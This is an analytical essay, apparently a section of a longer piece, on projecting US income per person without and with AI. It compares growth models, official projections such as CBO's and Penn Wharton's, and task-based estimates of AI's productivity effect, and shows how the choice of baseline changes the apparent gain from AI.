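The essay *Report likelihood ratios*, which appeared within weeks of Philippon's paper, objects that he never measured how strongly the data favour his model. The natural measure is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed data under one model divided by their probability under the other. For US TFP since 1954, the essay calculates a ratio of about 50 in favour of additive growth.

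Almost all of that advantage came from assumptions about the errors. TFP growth has become less volatile since 1954. The additive model fits this automatically, because shocks of a constant size become smaller in percentage terms as TFP rises. The simple exponential model assumes percentage shocks of constant size, so it fits the calmer decades badly even if its trend is right. Once both models included a term for changing volatility, the ratio fell to 1.56. At that ratio, someone who began with even odds would give additive growth a 61 percent probability.

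The essay's other objection concerns the length of the data. Philippon's British series has three breaks, and a model with three breaks can fit almost anything better than a single exponential curve can. When the essay gave the exponential model three breaks in the same years, the exponential model fitted far better than the additive one. The calculated ratio was 3,742 to 1, although the essay cautions that a number this large is probably more a sign of possible errors in the calculation than a measure of relative fit. *Is growth linear, not exponential?* accepts additive growth for recent decades but notes that TFP and GDP have clearly risen faster than a straight line over long periods, and that GDP has risen faster than an exponential over very long ones.

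Philippon returned to the question in *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026). This Jones is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones, who drew the long US income series. The paper lets the trend drift over time in both models and compares the probabilities that each assigned to actual TFP ten years later. It starts with 90 percent of the weight on the exponential model. The US data were inconclusive until about 1960, partly because the jump in the 1930s looks like the upward curve of exponential growth. By 2022 nearly all the weight had moved to the additive model.

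This result answers much of the objection about volatility. The additive model still does better when both models allow volatility to change three times. It also does better on a simpler measure that ignores volatility: the typical error of its central forecasts is 0.26, against 0.40 for the other model (with TFP set to 1 in 1890). The objection about older data remains, since the new tests begin in 1890 for the United States and 1950 for other countries.

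The additive model performed better in every country in the 2022 paper, but only in "most" countries in the February 2026 version. The text of that version names Ireland as the exception, but its table of forecast errors shows Greece instead. In the abstract of the latest version, from July 2026, Jones and colleagues claim "strong evidence" only for the United States and describe the international series as consistent with additive growth.

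If there is no new technological revolution, slow, additive growth is therefore a serious possibility, especially for the United States. The evidence that growth was additive in earlier eras is much weaker.

### Statistical ranges to 2100

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, estimated the range of future growth without first choosing one model of the trend. They did this partly for climate policy, since a richer world would probably emit more carbon. Their central estimate is that world income per person will grow by 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

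The study compared a survey of experts with a statistical technique. In the survey, experts on economic growth gave a central guess and percentiles for future growth rates. The statistical technique, developed by Ulrich Müller and Mark Watson, filters out booms and slumps and keeps only slow movements. It reduces a long series of growth rates to a few averages, weighted by long cosine waves, and uses these to estimate how much average growth might vary over the coming decades. The calculation allows for several possibilities about persistence, including growth that returns to a fixed average and growth whose average drifts.

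A standard deviation of 1.1 points in average growth makes a large difference to income when compounded over ninety years. Income in 2100 would be 2.4 times its starting level with growth of 1.0 percent a year, 6.5 times with 2.1 percent, and 17 times with 3.2 percent. The earlier unit-root example implies a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points for average growth to 2100, even after allowing for error in g. Yearly shocks largely average out over that period, so most of the wider spread must come from uncertainty about the underlying growth rate. The 1.1-point spread is also for world growth, so it can't simply be placed around the US trend line.

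Müller, Stock and Watson (2022), in *An Econometric Model of International Growth Dynamics for Long-Horizon Forecasting*, extended the statistical approach to 113 countries, with data from 1900 to 2017. Their model gives all the countries a shared long-run component and lets the gaps between them close at different speeds, some so slowly that they may not close within a century. A single country's history contains few long swings, so using data from all the countries narrows the forecast range for each one. Even so, the ranges for growth over the next hundred years are very wide.

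### What these ranges leave out

These ranges are wide, but they give little information about explosive growth. If Christensen and colleagues' estimate followed a normal distribution, the chance that world growth averages above 5 percent until 2100 would be about 1 in 240, and the chance that it averages above 10 percent would be less than one in a trillion. Nobody should be that confident about anything in 2100. The tiny probability comes from extending a bell curve far beyond the growth rates used to estimate it, and the century of data behind those rates includes no period in which AI did most human work.

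Past forecasters would have had the same problem. Jones and colleagues' two models both underestimated the 1950s because neither could predict the jump of the 1930s. Philippon calculates that someone applying his method in 1830 would not have recognised the British break until about 1850. More yearly observations from the same era don't help much, because the period from 1870 to 2024 contains only two separate spans as long as the one from 2024 to 2100.

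One alternative is to treat changes of era as rare events with a probability of their own. Philippon sketches a model in which TFP normally rises by a constant amount b, but each year there is a small chance p of a new era:

expected increase in A = (1 − p)b + pξA

Here ξ is the average size of the new yearly increment as a share of TFP at the time of the break. From the breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930, he estimates that p is 0.5 to 1 percent a year, which implies a 32 to 53 percent chance of at least one new era by 2100.

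Three breaks are very little evidence, and their sizes differ widely, with new increments of 0.35, 0.82 and 3.26 percent of TFP at the time. The estimate of p also doesn't depend on which technologies people are developing, so it would have been the same if nobody had invented AI. If a break as large as the one around 1930 happened now, TFP would grow by 3.26 percent a year, which implies income growth of about 4.7 percent a year once investment had adjusted. That rate would then decline. Faster growth would require a larger break than any in Philippon's record, so its probability has to be estimated from evidence about AI itself.

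## Setting the path without AI

The gain from AI in any scenario depends on the no-AI path, which has to be estimated because nobody can observe the same economy both with and without AI. Many charts use the historical trend, which is right only if GDP per capita would have kept growing by about 2 percent a year without AI. But much of the growth since the 1950s came from sources that are running out.

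### Where the 2 percent came from

Growth accounting divides growth among its sources. Charles Jones treats GDP per person as the product of four things: TFP, human capital per person (the skills that people gain from education), the share of the population with jobs, and a term for capital relative to output. Because the four multiply, their growth rates add. These are Jones's approximate figures for the United States since the 1950s:

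| Source of growth in GDP per person | Points per year |
| --- | --- |
| Human capital | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Capital relative to output | 0.0 |
| TFP, from more intensive research | 0.7 |
| TFP, from better use of talent | 0.3 |
| TFP, from population growth | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 |

Capital adds nothing in Jones's method because it has grown about as fast as output. The method attributes new machines to the ideas and skills that made them worth buying. The more usual method, which RAND describes, counts growth in capital per hour worked as a separate source of growth. This difference is one reason the 1.3 points for TFP exceed the published figures for private business, which show TFP growth of 1.1 percent a year from 1990 to 2003 and 0.6 percent from 2003 to 2022.

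The human capital figure comes from schooling. Over the twentieth century, the average American worker's education rose by just under a year per decade. Each extra year raises productivity by about 6 percent, so schooling added a little over half a percentage point to annual growth. Recent cohorts have hardly more education than earlier ones, so this source of growth is already shrinking.

Most of the other sources of growth have limits too. The share of people in work can't pass 100 percent. Investment in research, software and other intellectual property rose from around 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent, and that share must eventually level off. Talent was badly misallocated in 1960, when white men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers. By 2010 they made up 60 percent, so there is less left to gain from allocating talent better, though women were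 still only 12 percent of inventors in 2020.

Only the 0.3 points from population growth, about 15 percent of the total, can last indefinitely. But the other sources, though temporary, have already lasted more than half a century, so the breakdown is little help in predicting when growth will slow.

### Why ideas need more and more researchers

The table includes population growth because average income depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people are looking for them. The total matters because any number of people can use the same idea at once, such as the design of a vaccine, whereas a million workers need a million computers.

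Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones pioneered, adds that ideas get harder to find. A standard form of its equation is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is the number of researchers and c is a constant. λ allows for duplicated work, since doubling the number of researchers may less than double the discoveries. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could sustain constant growth for ever. If β is positive, growth stays constant only when the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate, which requires

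growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of R

The best-known evidence for a positive β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which Jones wrote with Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. The density of computer chips grew by a steady 35 percent a year for about half a century. By the 2010s, sustaining that growth took 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, so research productivity, meaning growth divided by research effort, had fallen by a factor of 18. Bloom and colleagues also found declines in agriculture, health innovation and individual firms. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2024) compares the economy to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

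In the long run, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, because the share of people doing research cannot rise forever. The US population has grown by roughly 1 percent a year since the 1950s, so Jones's 0.3 points imply that λ ÷ β is about 0.3. As a rough check, research effort would have to grow by 3.3 percent a year at that ratio to produce the 1.0 points that come from population growth and research intensity together, and US research employment grew by 3.2 percent a year between 1981 and 2002.

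US research employment grew by only 2.1 percent a year from 2002 to 2014. Its growth also slowed in the European Union and, much more sharply, in Japan. US TFP growth fell at about the same time, as the theory predicts, but one slowdown is weak evidence for the theory, particularly when discoveries can take decades to affect output.

Under the same formula, slower population growth implies slower income growth. CBO projects that the US population will grow by 0.1 percent a year from 2037 to 2056 and then shrink. If every country that does research followed the same pattern, income growth would eventually fall to about 0.03 percent a year and then stop.

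That outcome is a long way off, for two reasons. Ideas cross borders, and China and India each have as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, so global research can keep expanding even if American research does not. (AI that could do research would loosen the link to population altogether.) The slowdown would also be gradual. Suppose that research effort stopped growing today and that all the other temporary sources of growth vanished. With λ at 1, the equation gives growth after t years of

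1.0 ÷ (1 + t/30) percent a year

Growth would drop immediately from 2 percent to 1 percent, as education, employment and better use of talent stopped contributing, then halve again over the next 30 years. This assumption is pessimistic and useful mainly as a lower bound.

### The candidate paths

Official projections use more detailed information about the coming decades. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel, 2026) splits growth in potential GDP, the output that the economy could sustain with its labour and capital fully in use, into growth of the labour force and growth of output per worker. The potential labour force grew by 0.7 percent a year from 2008 to 2025, and CBO expects it to grow by only 0.4 percent a year from now on. CBO projects that growth in potential output per worker will rise from 1.3 percent a year to 1.6 percent for the rest of this decade, then fall to 1.4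 percent.

CBO projects that actual GDP will grow by 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036, or 1.5 percent per person after subtracting population growth of 0.3 percent. The Peterson Foundation, which campaigns on the national debt, reports that CBO's projected GDP growth averages 1.7 percent a year over thirty years. That implies growth of about 1.6 percent a year from 2037 to 2056. Population growth averages 0.1 percent in those years, so GDP per person still grows by about 1.5 percent a year even though total growth slows.

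The Penn Wharton Budget Model projects a clearer demographic slowdown, with GDP growing 1.8 percent a year in the decade to 2036, 1.6 percent in the next decade and 1.3 percent in the one after. If population growth declines evenly between the model's first and last values, GDP per person grows about 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2 percent a year in those decades. One cause of the slowdown is an ageing population, which lowers the share of people over 15 who have or want a job from 64.5 to 62.2 percent.

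The Trump administration is far more optimistic, expecting GDP to grow by 3.0 percent a year, or about 2.7 percent per person, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute. But Bove (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce* that the administration is partly counting on AI to make up for a smaller workforce, so its figure is unsuitable as a no-AI path.

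Each path in the next table starts from $85,000 in 2024, in 2024 prices. For 2025 and 2026, the CBO and Penn Wharton rows each use their projection's first-decade growth rate. Both projections end in 2056, so each row continues to 2100 at its average rate for the last years of the projection, 1.5 percent for CBO and 1.2 percent for Penn Wharton.

| Path | Yearly growth per person | Income in 2050 | Income in 2100 |
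| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend, rounded up | 2.0% | $142,000 | $383,000 |
| Trend, rounded down | 1.9% | $139,000 | $355,000 |
| CBO, extended | 1.5% | $125,000 | $264,000 |
| Penn Wharton, extended | 1.4%, falling to 1.2% | $120,000 | $218,000 |
| Research effort frozen | 1.0%, falling to 0.3% | $103,000 | $124,000 |

Philippon's additive path, which reaches $113,000 and $173,000, falls between the last two rows.

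Using CBO's projection instead of the 1.9 percent trend lowers income in 2050 by about $13,500, more than three times what the small AI boost on the Dallas chart adds. By 2100, the highest path without AI is three times the lowest.

About 1.5 percent a year seems the most defensible central assumption for growth to 2050. It lies between the average rates since 1973 (1.7 percent) and since 2007 (1.2 percent), and it is also the rate left if education stops contributing to Jones's 2 percent and nothing else changes. The case for 2 percent is its long record. As Jones says, projecting it forward has "worked out very well historically", and anyone who predicted a slowdown in 1930 or 1950 would have been wrong. None of these rates is precise. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) gives about a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by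 an average of between 2.7 and 5.1 percent a year to 2036.

### Counting AI twice

Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor are already part of the historical trend, and none of them permanently raised growth above 2 percent. Jones suggests that AI may likewise only "postpone a slowdown". If so, adding AI's contribution to the 2 percent trend would count it twice.

Let a be the number of percentage points that AI adds to yearly growth, and d the amount by which growth would have fallen below the trend without AI. Then

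growth above the trend = a − d

The Dallas chart shows AI boosting annual growth by 0.3 percentage points for ten years. If d is zero, the trend is the no-AI path, and the boost lifts income 3 percent above it. If d is 0.3, income stays on the trend line. In both cases income ends up 3 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but in the second case the chart doesn't show the gain.

The steadiness of US growth suggests that a and d have roughly cancelled out across past technologies. We can't use it to estimate d for any one of them, because nobody knows how fast the country would have grown without a technology such as electricity. AI could still break the pattern if a is unusually large.

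AI may also displace other progress. Large US technology firms have committed around $650 billion to AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Bove. Without AI, some of that money, and some of the talent now working on AI, would have gone into something else. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, also mention the possibility that smaller productivity gains from other sources will offset the gains from AI.

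In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. A trend that ends in 2024 therefore reflects very little effect from generative AI. The problem is that extending this trend assumes future technologies will be as useful as past ones.

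Official projections can lead to double counting more directly, because some explicitly include AI. CBO assumes AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the business sector over the coming decade, which leaves output 1 percent higher in 2036 than it would be without AI. Anyone who adds an estimate of AI's total effect to CBO's projection should first remove that 1 percent, which lowers growth in GDP per person to about 1.4 percent a year until 2036. Later years are harder to correct because CBO has not published its AI assumptions for them.

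### One AI path, five different gains

Dynan and colleagues avoid the problem by defining their scenarios as additions to what CBO already assumes. In the mildest scenario, AI adds 0.5 percentage points to annual TFP growth in the business sector, raising it from 1.1 to 1.6 percent. That sector is about three quarters of the economy, so this directly adds 0.38 points to annual GDP growth. Faster TFP growth also encourages investment, and GDP ends up about 5 percent above CBO's projection after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 16 percent after thirty.

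If income per person is 100 in 2026, it reaches 156 in 2056 under CBO's projection, and 181 with the extra 16 percent. The table compares 181 with each candidate no-AI path.

| Path without AI | Income in 2056 (2026 = 100) | Apparent gain from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research effort frozen | 123 | 47% |
| Penn Wharton | 147 | 23% |
| CBO | 156 | 16% |
| 1.9 percent trend | 176 | 3% |
| 2.0 percent trend | 181 | 0% |

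On a chart that uses 2 percent growth as the baseline, an AI boom that raises annual business productivity growth by half a percentage point for three decades would thus appear to have achieved nothing. Measured against the lowest path, the same boom would look like one of the largest economic events of the century.

The choice of baseline matters much less when growth is very fast. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15 percent a year, so subtracting a baseline of 1.5 points rather than 2 makes little difference. Chart-makers need to justify their baseline more carefully when the claimed effect of AI is smaller.

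Calling that path a "baseline" is not enough. The chart should give its growth rate per person, its source and date, and any AI effect that it already includes. It should also make clear whether "without AI" means that nobody ever invented AI or that AI stopped improving in 2026, and whether AI's contribution comes on top of other technologies or partly replaces them. For Dynan and colleagues' mildest scenario, a sufficient note would be:

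*No-AI-gains path: CBO projection of February 2026, about 1.5 percent a year per person, including a 1 percent gain from AI by 2036. AI line: 0.5 points of extra business TFP growth a year, with no offsetting slowdown in other technologies. Dotted line: 2 percent historical trend.*

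## Adding a boost from tasks that AI makes cheaper

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on growth by starting with individual tasks, such as drafting a contract or answering a customer. They estimate how many tasks AI can help with, how often firms will use it and how much it saves each time, then multiply these estimates together. The results range from less than 0.1 to about 1.5 percentage points of extra growth a year, mostly because economists disagree about the inputs rather than the method.

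### The basic calculation

Suppose that paperwork makes up 5 percent of an economy's costs and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 1 percent less, which is equivalent to a 1 percent rise in TFP. According to Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, the total gain is approximately the sum of all such savings, each weighted by the task's share of costs. When AI saves labour, that gives

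TFP gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those where firms adopt AI × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

A task is "exposed" if AI could do it or greatly speed it up. The theorem is a good approximation for small changes in an efficient economy. It covers cheaper production of existing goods and services, so the effects of new products and scientific discoveries have to be added separately.

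Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, made the best-known low estimate this way. The paper first circulated in April 2024, with these inputs:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

That is a gain of 0.71 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The first two inputs imply that AI affects only 4.6 percent of all tasks. By June 2024, when Nathan and Grimberg (2024) interviewed Acemoglu for *Gen AI*, a Goldman Sachs report, the upper bound had fallen to 0.66 percent, or 0.53 percent after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. Acemoglu also said that the dispute is more about timing than about the technology's ultimate promise, and that few if any transformative changes will come within ten years.

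### Changing one input at a time

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula but got a gain almost ten times as large. The table replaces Acemoglu's inputs with theirs, one after another.

| Input changed | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | TFP gain over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share adopted | 23% | 50% | 4.6% |
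| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 6.8% |

The final figure is 0.68 percentage points a year. Exposure makes the biggest difference and is also the weakest step in the calculation. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from ratings of whether language models and related software could save time on each task. The 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. As Aghion and Bunel acknowledge, that study counts tasks without weighting them by their share of GDP, although the formula requires this weighting.

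The case for a higher adoption rate is stronger. Both adoption rates come from the same study of computer vision, which found that replacing human work would pay for itself in 23 percent of suitable tasks at current costs. Using that number for ten years means assuming that AI doesn't get cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, the share rises to about 50 percent, and if they fall by 50 percent a year, it rises to about 80 percent. These figures are for computer vision, and language models may cost more or less to deploy.

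The two estimates of the saving are based on three experiments. Acemoglu averaged a 40 percent gain in professional writing and a 14 percent gain in customer support. Aghion and Bunel used 25 percent for customer support because the gain grew over the first few months. They also added an experiment in which a coding assistant saved programmers 56 percent of their time. Acemoglu had excluded it because the programming task was unusually simple. All three experiments tested assistants from 2023 or earlier, so they are poor evidence about AI that can finish a long job by itself. AI also tends to help most with routine cognitive work such as drafting and coding, according to *AI Economics* (2026), so the savings on other tasks may be smaller.

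Aghion and Bunel also give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points. The low end uses the low value for every input and the high end uses the high value for every input, so the range shows what the formula can produce but not how likely each result is.

Doubling the exposed share in Acemoglu's calculation to 40 percent, with everything else unchanged, gives a ten-year gain of 1.4 percent. The Penn Wharton Budget Model also uses 40 percent, and its September 2025 estimate is 1.5 percent by 2035, according to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), which collects 14 such forecasts. The two results are close partly by coincidence, because Penn Wharton also assumes that adoption spreads gradually and that the saving grows from about 25 to 40 percent over several decades.

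Economists at the OECD estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to US TFP growth, assuming a saving of 30 percent. With that saving, Acemoglu's formula gives gains that large only if firms use AI for about 15 to 35 percent of all tasks. The comparison is rough because the OECD model has several industries. Cheaper inputs from one industry help the others, but industries that AI barely improves take up a growing share of spending and slow total growth. The economists have since raised their range to 0.3 to 0.9 points in a revised abstract, which the blogger himaginary (2025) reproduces in *奇跡か伝説か* ("Miracle or Myth?").

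### From TFP to income per person

A TFP estimate needs two conversions before it can go on a chart of GDP per capita.

The first is from TFP to output per hour. As in Philippon's model, firms respond to higher TFP by adding capital. Once capital has grown in line with output,

growth of output per hour = growth of TFP ÷ labour share

With a labour share of 0.6, each point of TFP growth becomes about 1.7 points of growth in output per hour. Cunningham gives Aghion and Bunel's multiplier as about 1.5. The OECD's original estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP growth became 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth, and Acemoglu's 0.53 percent gain in TFP becomes about 0.9 percent in GDP. These larger figures include the effect of extra capital, which takes years to build, so the early gains are smaller.

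Failing to convert growth in total factor productivity (TFP) into growth in output per hour can cause large errors. If output per hour grows 1.5 points a year faster for ten years, income is about 16 percent higher at the end. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, also assumed 1.5 points for a decade but applied them to TFP in each industry. Cunningham quotes its result as GDP "almost 30%" higher. Dividing 1.5 points by a labour share of 0.6 gives 2.5 points a year, which compounds to 28 percent over the decade.

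The second conversion is from output per hour to output per person:

GDP per person = output per hour × hours per worker × share of the population in work

Growth in output per hour and growth in hours worked per person again add up to growth in income per person. If AI raises output per hour by 3 percent and people respond by working 1 percent fewer hours, income per person rises by only about 2 percent. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP is 32 percent above the no-AI path, but about 8 percent fewer people have jobs. Output per employed worker is therefore about 45 percent higher, and using that figure would greatly overstate the gain in income per person.

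### Goldman Sachs since 2023

The best-known high estimate comes from *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, published in March 2023 by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs. The paper estimates that generative AI could automate a quarter of US work tasks, and that this could raise labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, starting once adoption is widespread.

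Goldman's economists did not use Acemoglu's formula, but their estimate can be roughly compared with his. Dividing a TFP gain by the labour share, the last term in his formula, converts it into a gain in output per hour, equal to the share of tasks affected times the average saving. A 15 percent gain in output per hour from a quarter of tasks therefore implies an average saving of 60 percent, while Acemoglu uses 27 percent savings on 4.6 percent of tasks. Part of the gap arises because Goldman's Joseph Briggs includes the output of displaced workers who move into new jobs and new kinds of work. Acemoglu does not count such effects, which he calls "not a law of nature".

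Goldman's forecasts for GDP growth included less than the full 1.5 points. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reported that the bank expected AI to add 0.1 points to US growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027* gives two reasons for the smaller boost. The bank's forecasts already included ordinary technological progress, so adding the full AI effect would have counted some of that progress twice, and underlying productivity growth had been slowing.

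The bank's more recent forecasts are for growth as a whole. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) projects that productivity will grow 1.7 percent a year through 2029 and 1.9 percent a year in the early 2030s, and that potential GDP will grow 2.1 percent and then 2.3 percent. Subtracting the CBO's figure of 0.3 percent for population growth leaves about 1.8 and then 2.0 percent per person. So even one of the more optimistic banks, with AI included, expects growth per person to roughly match the historical trend. Fortune (2026) reported in March Goldman's view that AI was transforming investment "even without widespread productivity gains".

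### Rebuilding the Dallas line

Wynne and Derr took their boost of 0.3 points from the bottom of Goldman's range of 0.3 to 3.0 points. With trend growth of 1.9 percent, income grows by 2.2 percent a year for ten years and by 1.9 percent for the remaining 16:

$85,000 × 1.022^10 × 1.019^16 = about $142,800

The trend alone gives about $138,700, so the boost adds $4,100, or 3 percent. The percentage gain hardly depends on the underlying growth rate. It is also 3 percent if that rate is 1.5 percent, although the dollar amount is smaller. The start date does not affect the 2050 figure as long as all ten years of the boost fall before then.

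The chart labels the boosted line 2.1 percent, which does not quite match the text. Growth is 2.2 percent during the boost and averages 2.0 percent over the 26 years. A constant 2.1 percent would give about $145,900 in 2050, or $7,300 above the trend. That is nearly twice the gap produced by the temporary boost, though both gaps fit the article's description of "a few thousand dollars".

The next table applies the same calculation to the main estimates. The calculation multiplies TFP estimates by 1.5, holds hours and employment constant, and assumes growth returns to 1.9 percent after ten years.

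| Estimate | Extra growth in output per hour (points a year) | Gain in 2050 income | In dollars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acemoglu | 0.1 | 1% | $1,400 |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | 0.15 | 1.5% | $2,100 |
| Wynne and Derr | 0.3 | 3% | $4,100 |
| OECD, revised | 0.45–1.35 | 5–14% | $6,200–$19,500 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1.0 | 10% | $14,200 |
| Hatzius and colleagues | 1.5 | 16% | $21,800 |

The economist Jonathan Haskel, who works from investment in software, research and data instead of from tasks, expects AI to add as much as 1 point a year to US labour productivity growth, according to MS2Discovery. His estimate falls near the upper end. An extra 3.0 points of growth a year for ten years, the top of Goldman's range, would raise 2050 income by 34 percent, or about $46,700.

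### When the boost ends

All the gains in the table are level effects, meaning they raise GDP per capita without permanently raising its growth rate. From 2034, the Dallas path stays 3 percent above the trend. If the extra 0.3 points of annual growth never ended, GDP per capita would be 8 percent above the trend in 2050 and 25 percent above it in 2100. The two paths would be identical until 2034, so even perfect data from the first ten years could not distinguish them.

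In dollars, even the level effect seems to grow, from $4,100 in 2050 to $10,600 in 2100, because 3 percent of a larger income is more money. A widening dollar gap is therefore not evidence of a growth effect.

There is good reason to expect the boost from cheaper tasks to end. A firm that adopts AI for its paperwork gets the saving only once, so growth gets no further boost after every firm has done so. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this to the light bulb, which permanently raised productivity, or output per hour, but raised the growth rate of productivity only while it was spreading. The computer and internet boom fits this pattern. In figures that Aghion and Bunel present, US labour productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995, 2.2 percent during the boom from 1996 to 2007, and 1.0 percent from 2008 to 2017. Penn Wharton's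 estimated gain from AI also grows more slowly over time, reaching 1.5 percent by 2035, nearly 3 percent by 2055 and 3.7 percent by 2075.

A lasting growth effect would have to come from somewhere else, most plausibly from faster research. Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel, in *Ignore the doomsayers*, call the 0.68-point estimate a lower bound because it leaves out AI's ability to help produce ideas. A 2023 calculation by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, which Cunningham summarises, shows how much this could matter. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and they account for 60 percent of the economy, output rises by 18 percent over ten years. They then add a permanent extra point of growth from innovation. After 20 years with baseline growth of 1.5 percent,

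1.015^20 × 1.18 × (1.025 ÷ 1.015)^20 = 1.35 × 1.18 × 1.22 = 1.93

So output nearly doubles, and the growth effect, at 22 percent, has already overtaken the level effect.

However, the permanent extra percentage point of growth is an assumption. In semi-endogenous growth theory, AI would raise growth permanently only if it kept increasing total research effort.

### How the Anthropic Institute scenarios work

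Korinek and colleagues also start from the task-based calculation. The Anthropic Institute, which is linked to the AI developer Anthropic, published their paper in September 2026. Their results are labeled "2030", but the three scenarios run only to January of that year. The table shows the main inputs and results.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
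| How often it is in use for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all human work affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost reduction each time | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of uses that replace a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, above no-AI path | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital, above no-AI path | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| GDP, above no-AI path | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last 12 months | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

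The scenarios all start from the same point in mid-2026. Records of Claude use at work suggest that AI affects 14 percent of tasks, with each task weighted by its wages. Business surveys suggest that firms use AI on those tasks about 10 percent of the time, so it is used for only about 1.4 percent of work. The 14 percent and 10 percent shares then follow S-shaped curves to their 2030 values, which are assumptions chosen to span published ratings of what AI could do and a range of adoption speeds.

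The next step is Hulten's theorem. The paper expresses the gain on each task as a logarithm, a, which is 0.45 in the substantial scenario. This is equivalent to a 57 percent rise in productivity, or a 36 percent fall in cost. With a labour share of 0.6,

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

This slightly overstates the gain because tasks depend on one another. The paper sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.5. If one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, firms want only about 5 percent more of it, so they spend a smaller share of their money on it. The tasks that AI has not improved then count for more of the total cost, which reduces the value of making the first task cheaper still. Let s be the share of costs that AI affects at the start, here 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.072. The exact formula for σ = 0.5 is

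TFP gain, in logs = −2 × ln[1 − s(1 − e^(−a/2))]

The gain falls only from 0.032 to 0.029 in the substantial scenario, but from 0.144 to 0.122 in the extreme one. Over longer periods, slow tasks can become the main limit on growth.

GDP rises much more than TFP because AI also leads firms to add capital. When software takes over a worker's task, the firm needs computers and data centres in place of labour, even if the cost saving is small. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8.3 percent. TFP contributes about 3 percentage points and additional capital more than 5, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. Multiplying the TFP gain by the usual 1.5 would give a GDP gain of less than 5 percent.

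The results depend heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. The paper assumes the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns. If it grew by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent. If investors supplied unlimited capital at the old rate of return, GDP would be 43 percent above that path. The paper's last step models displaced workers' search for new jobs, which has large effects on wages in the extreme scenario.

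Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults and ran their answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. The survey shows that such expectations are common, but it is weak evidence about what AI will do.

### Why faster innovation adds so little

Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030 than it would have been without AI. Research spending is a share of GDP, so when AI raises GDP by 32 percent, research spending also rises by 32 percent, or 0.28 in logs. Because ideas get harder to find, the paper estimates that the long-run increase in ideas is about 0.35 times as large:

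0.35 × 0.28 = 0.098

That would eventually mean about 10 percent more ideas, but most of the increase takes decades to arrive.

This finding arises partly because, in the model, AI speeds up research only by making the goods and services that research uses cheaper, and new ideas don't make AI better. Any gains from AI improving itself must already be in the assumed values of a. The model therefore can't produce runaway growth, and Korinek and colleagues describe their innovation effects as likely a lower bound. The result is good evidence that ordinary research gains arrive slowly, but it doesn't rule out a much faster feedback loop.

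### Why the extreme line stops in 2030

Korinek and colleagues say they do not go past 2030 mainly because their model leaves out advances in robotics. They assume that AI affects only cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers. That simplification is reasonable for a few years but poor for several decades.

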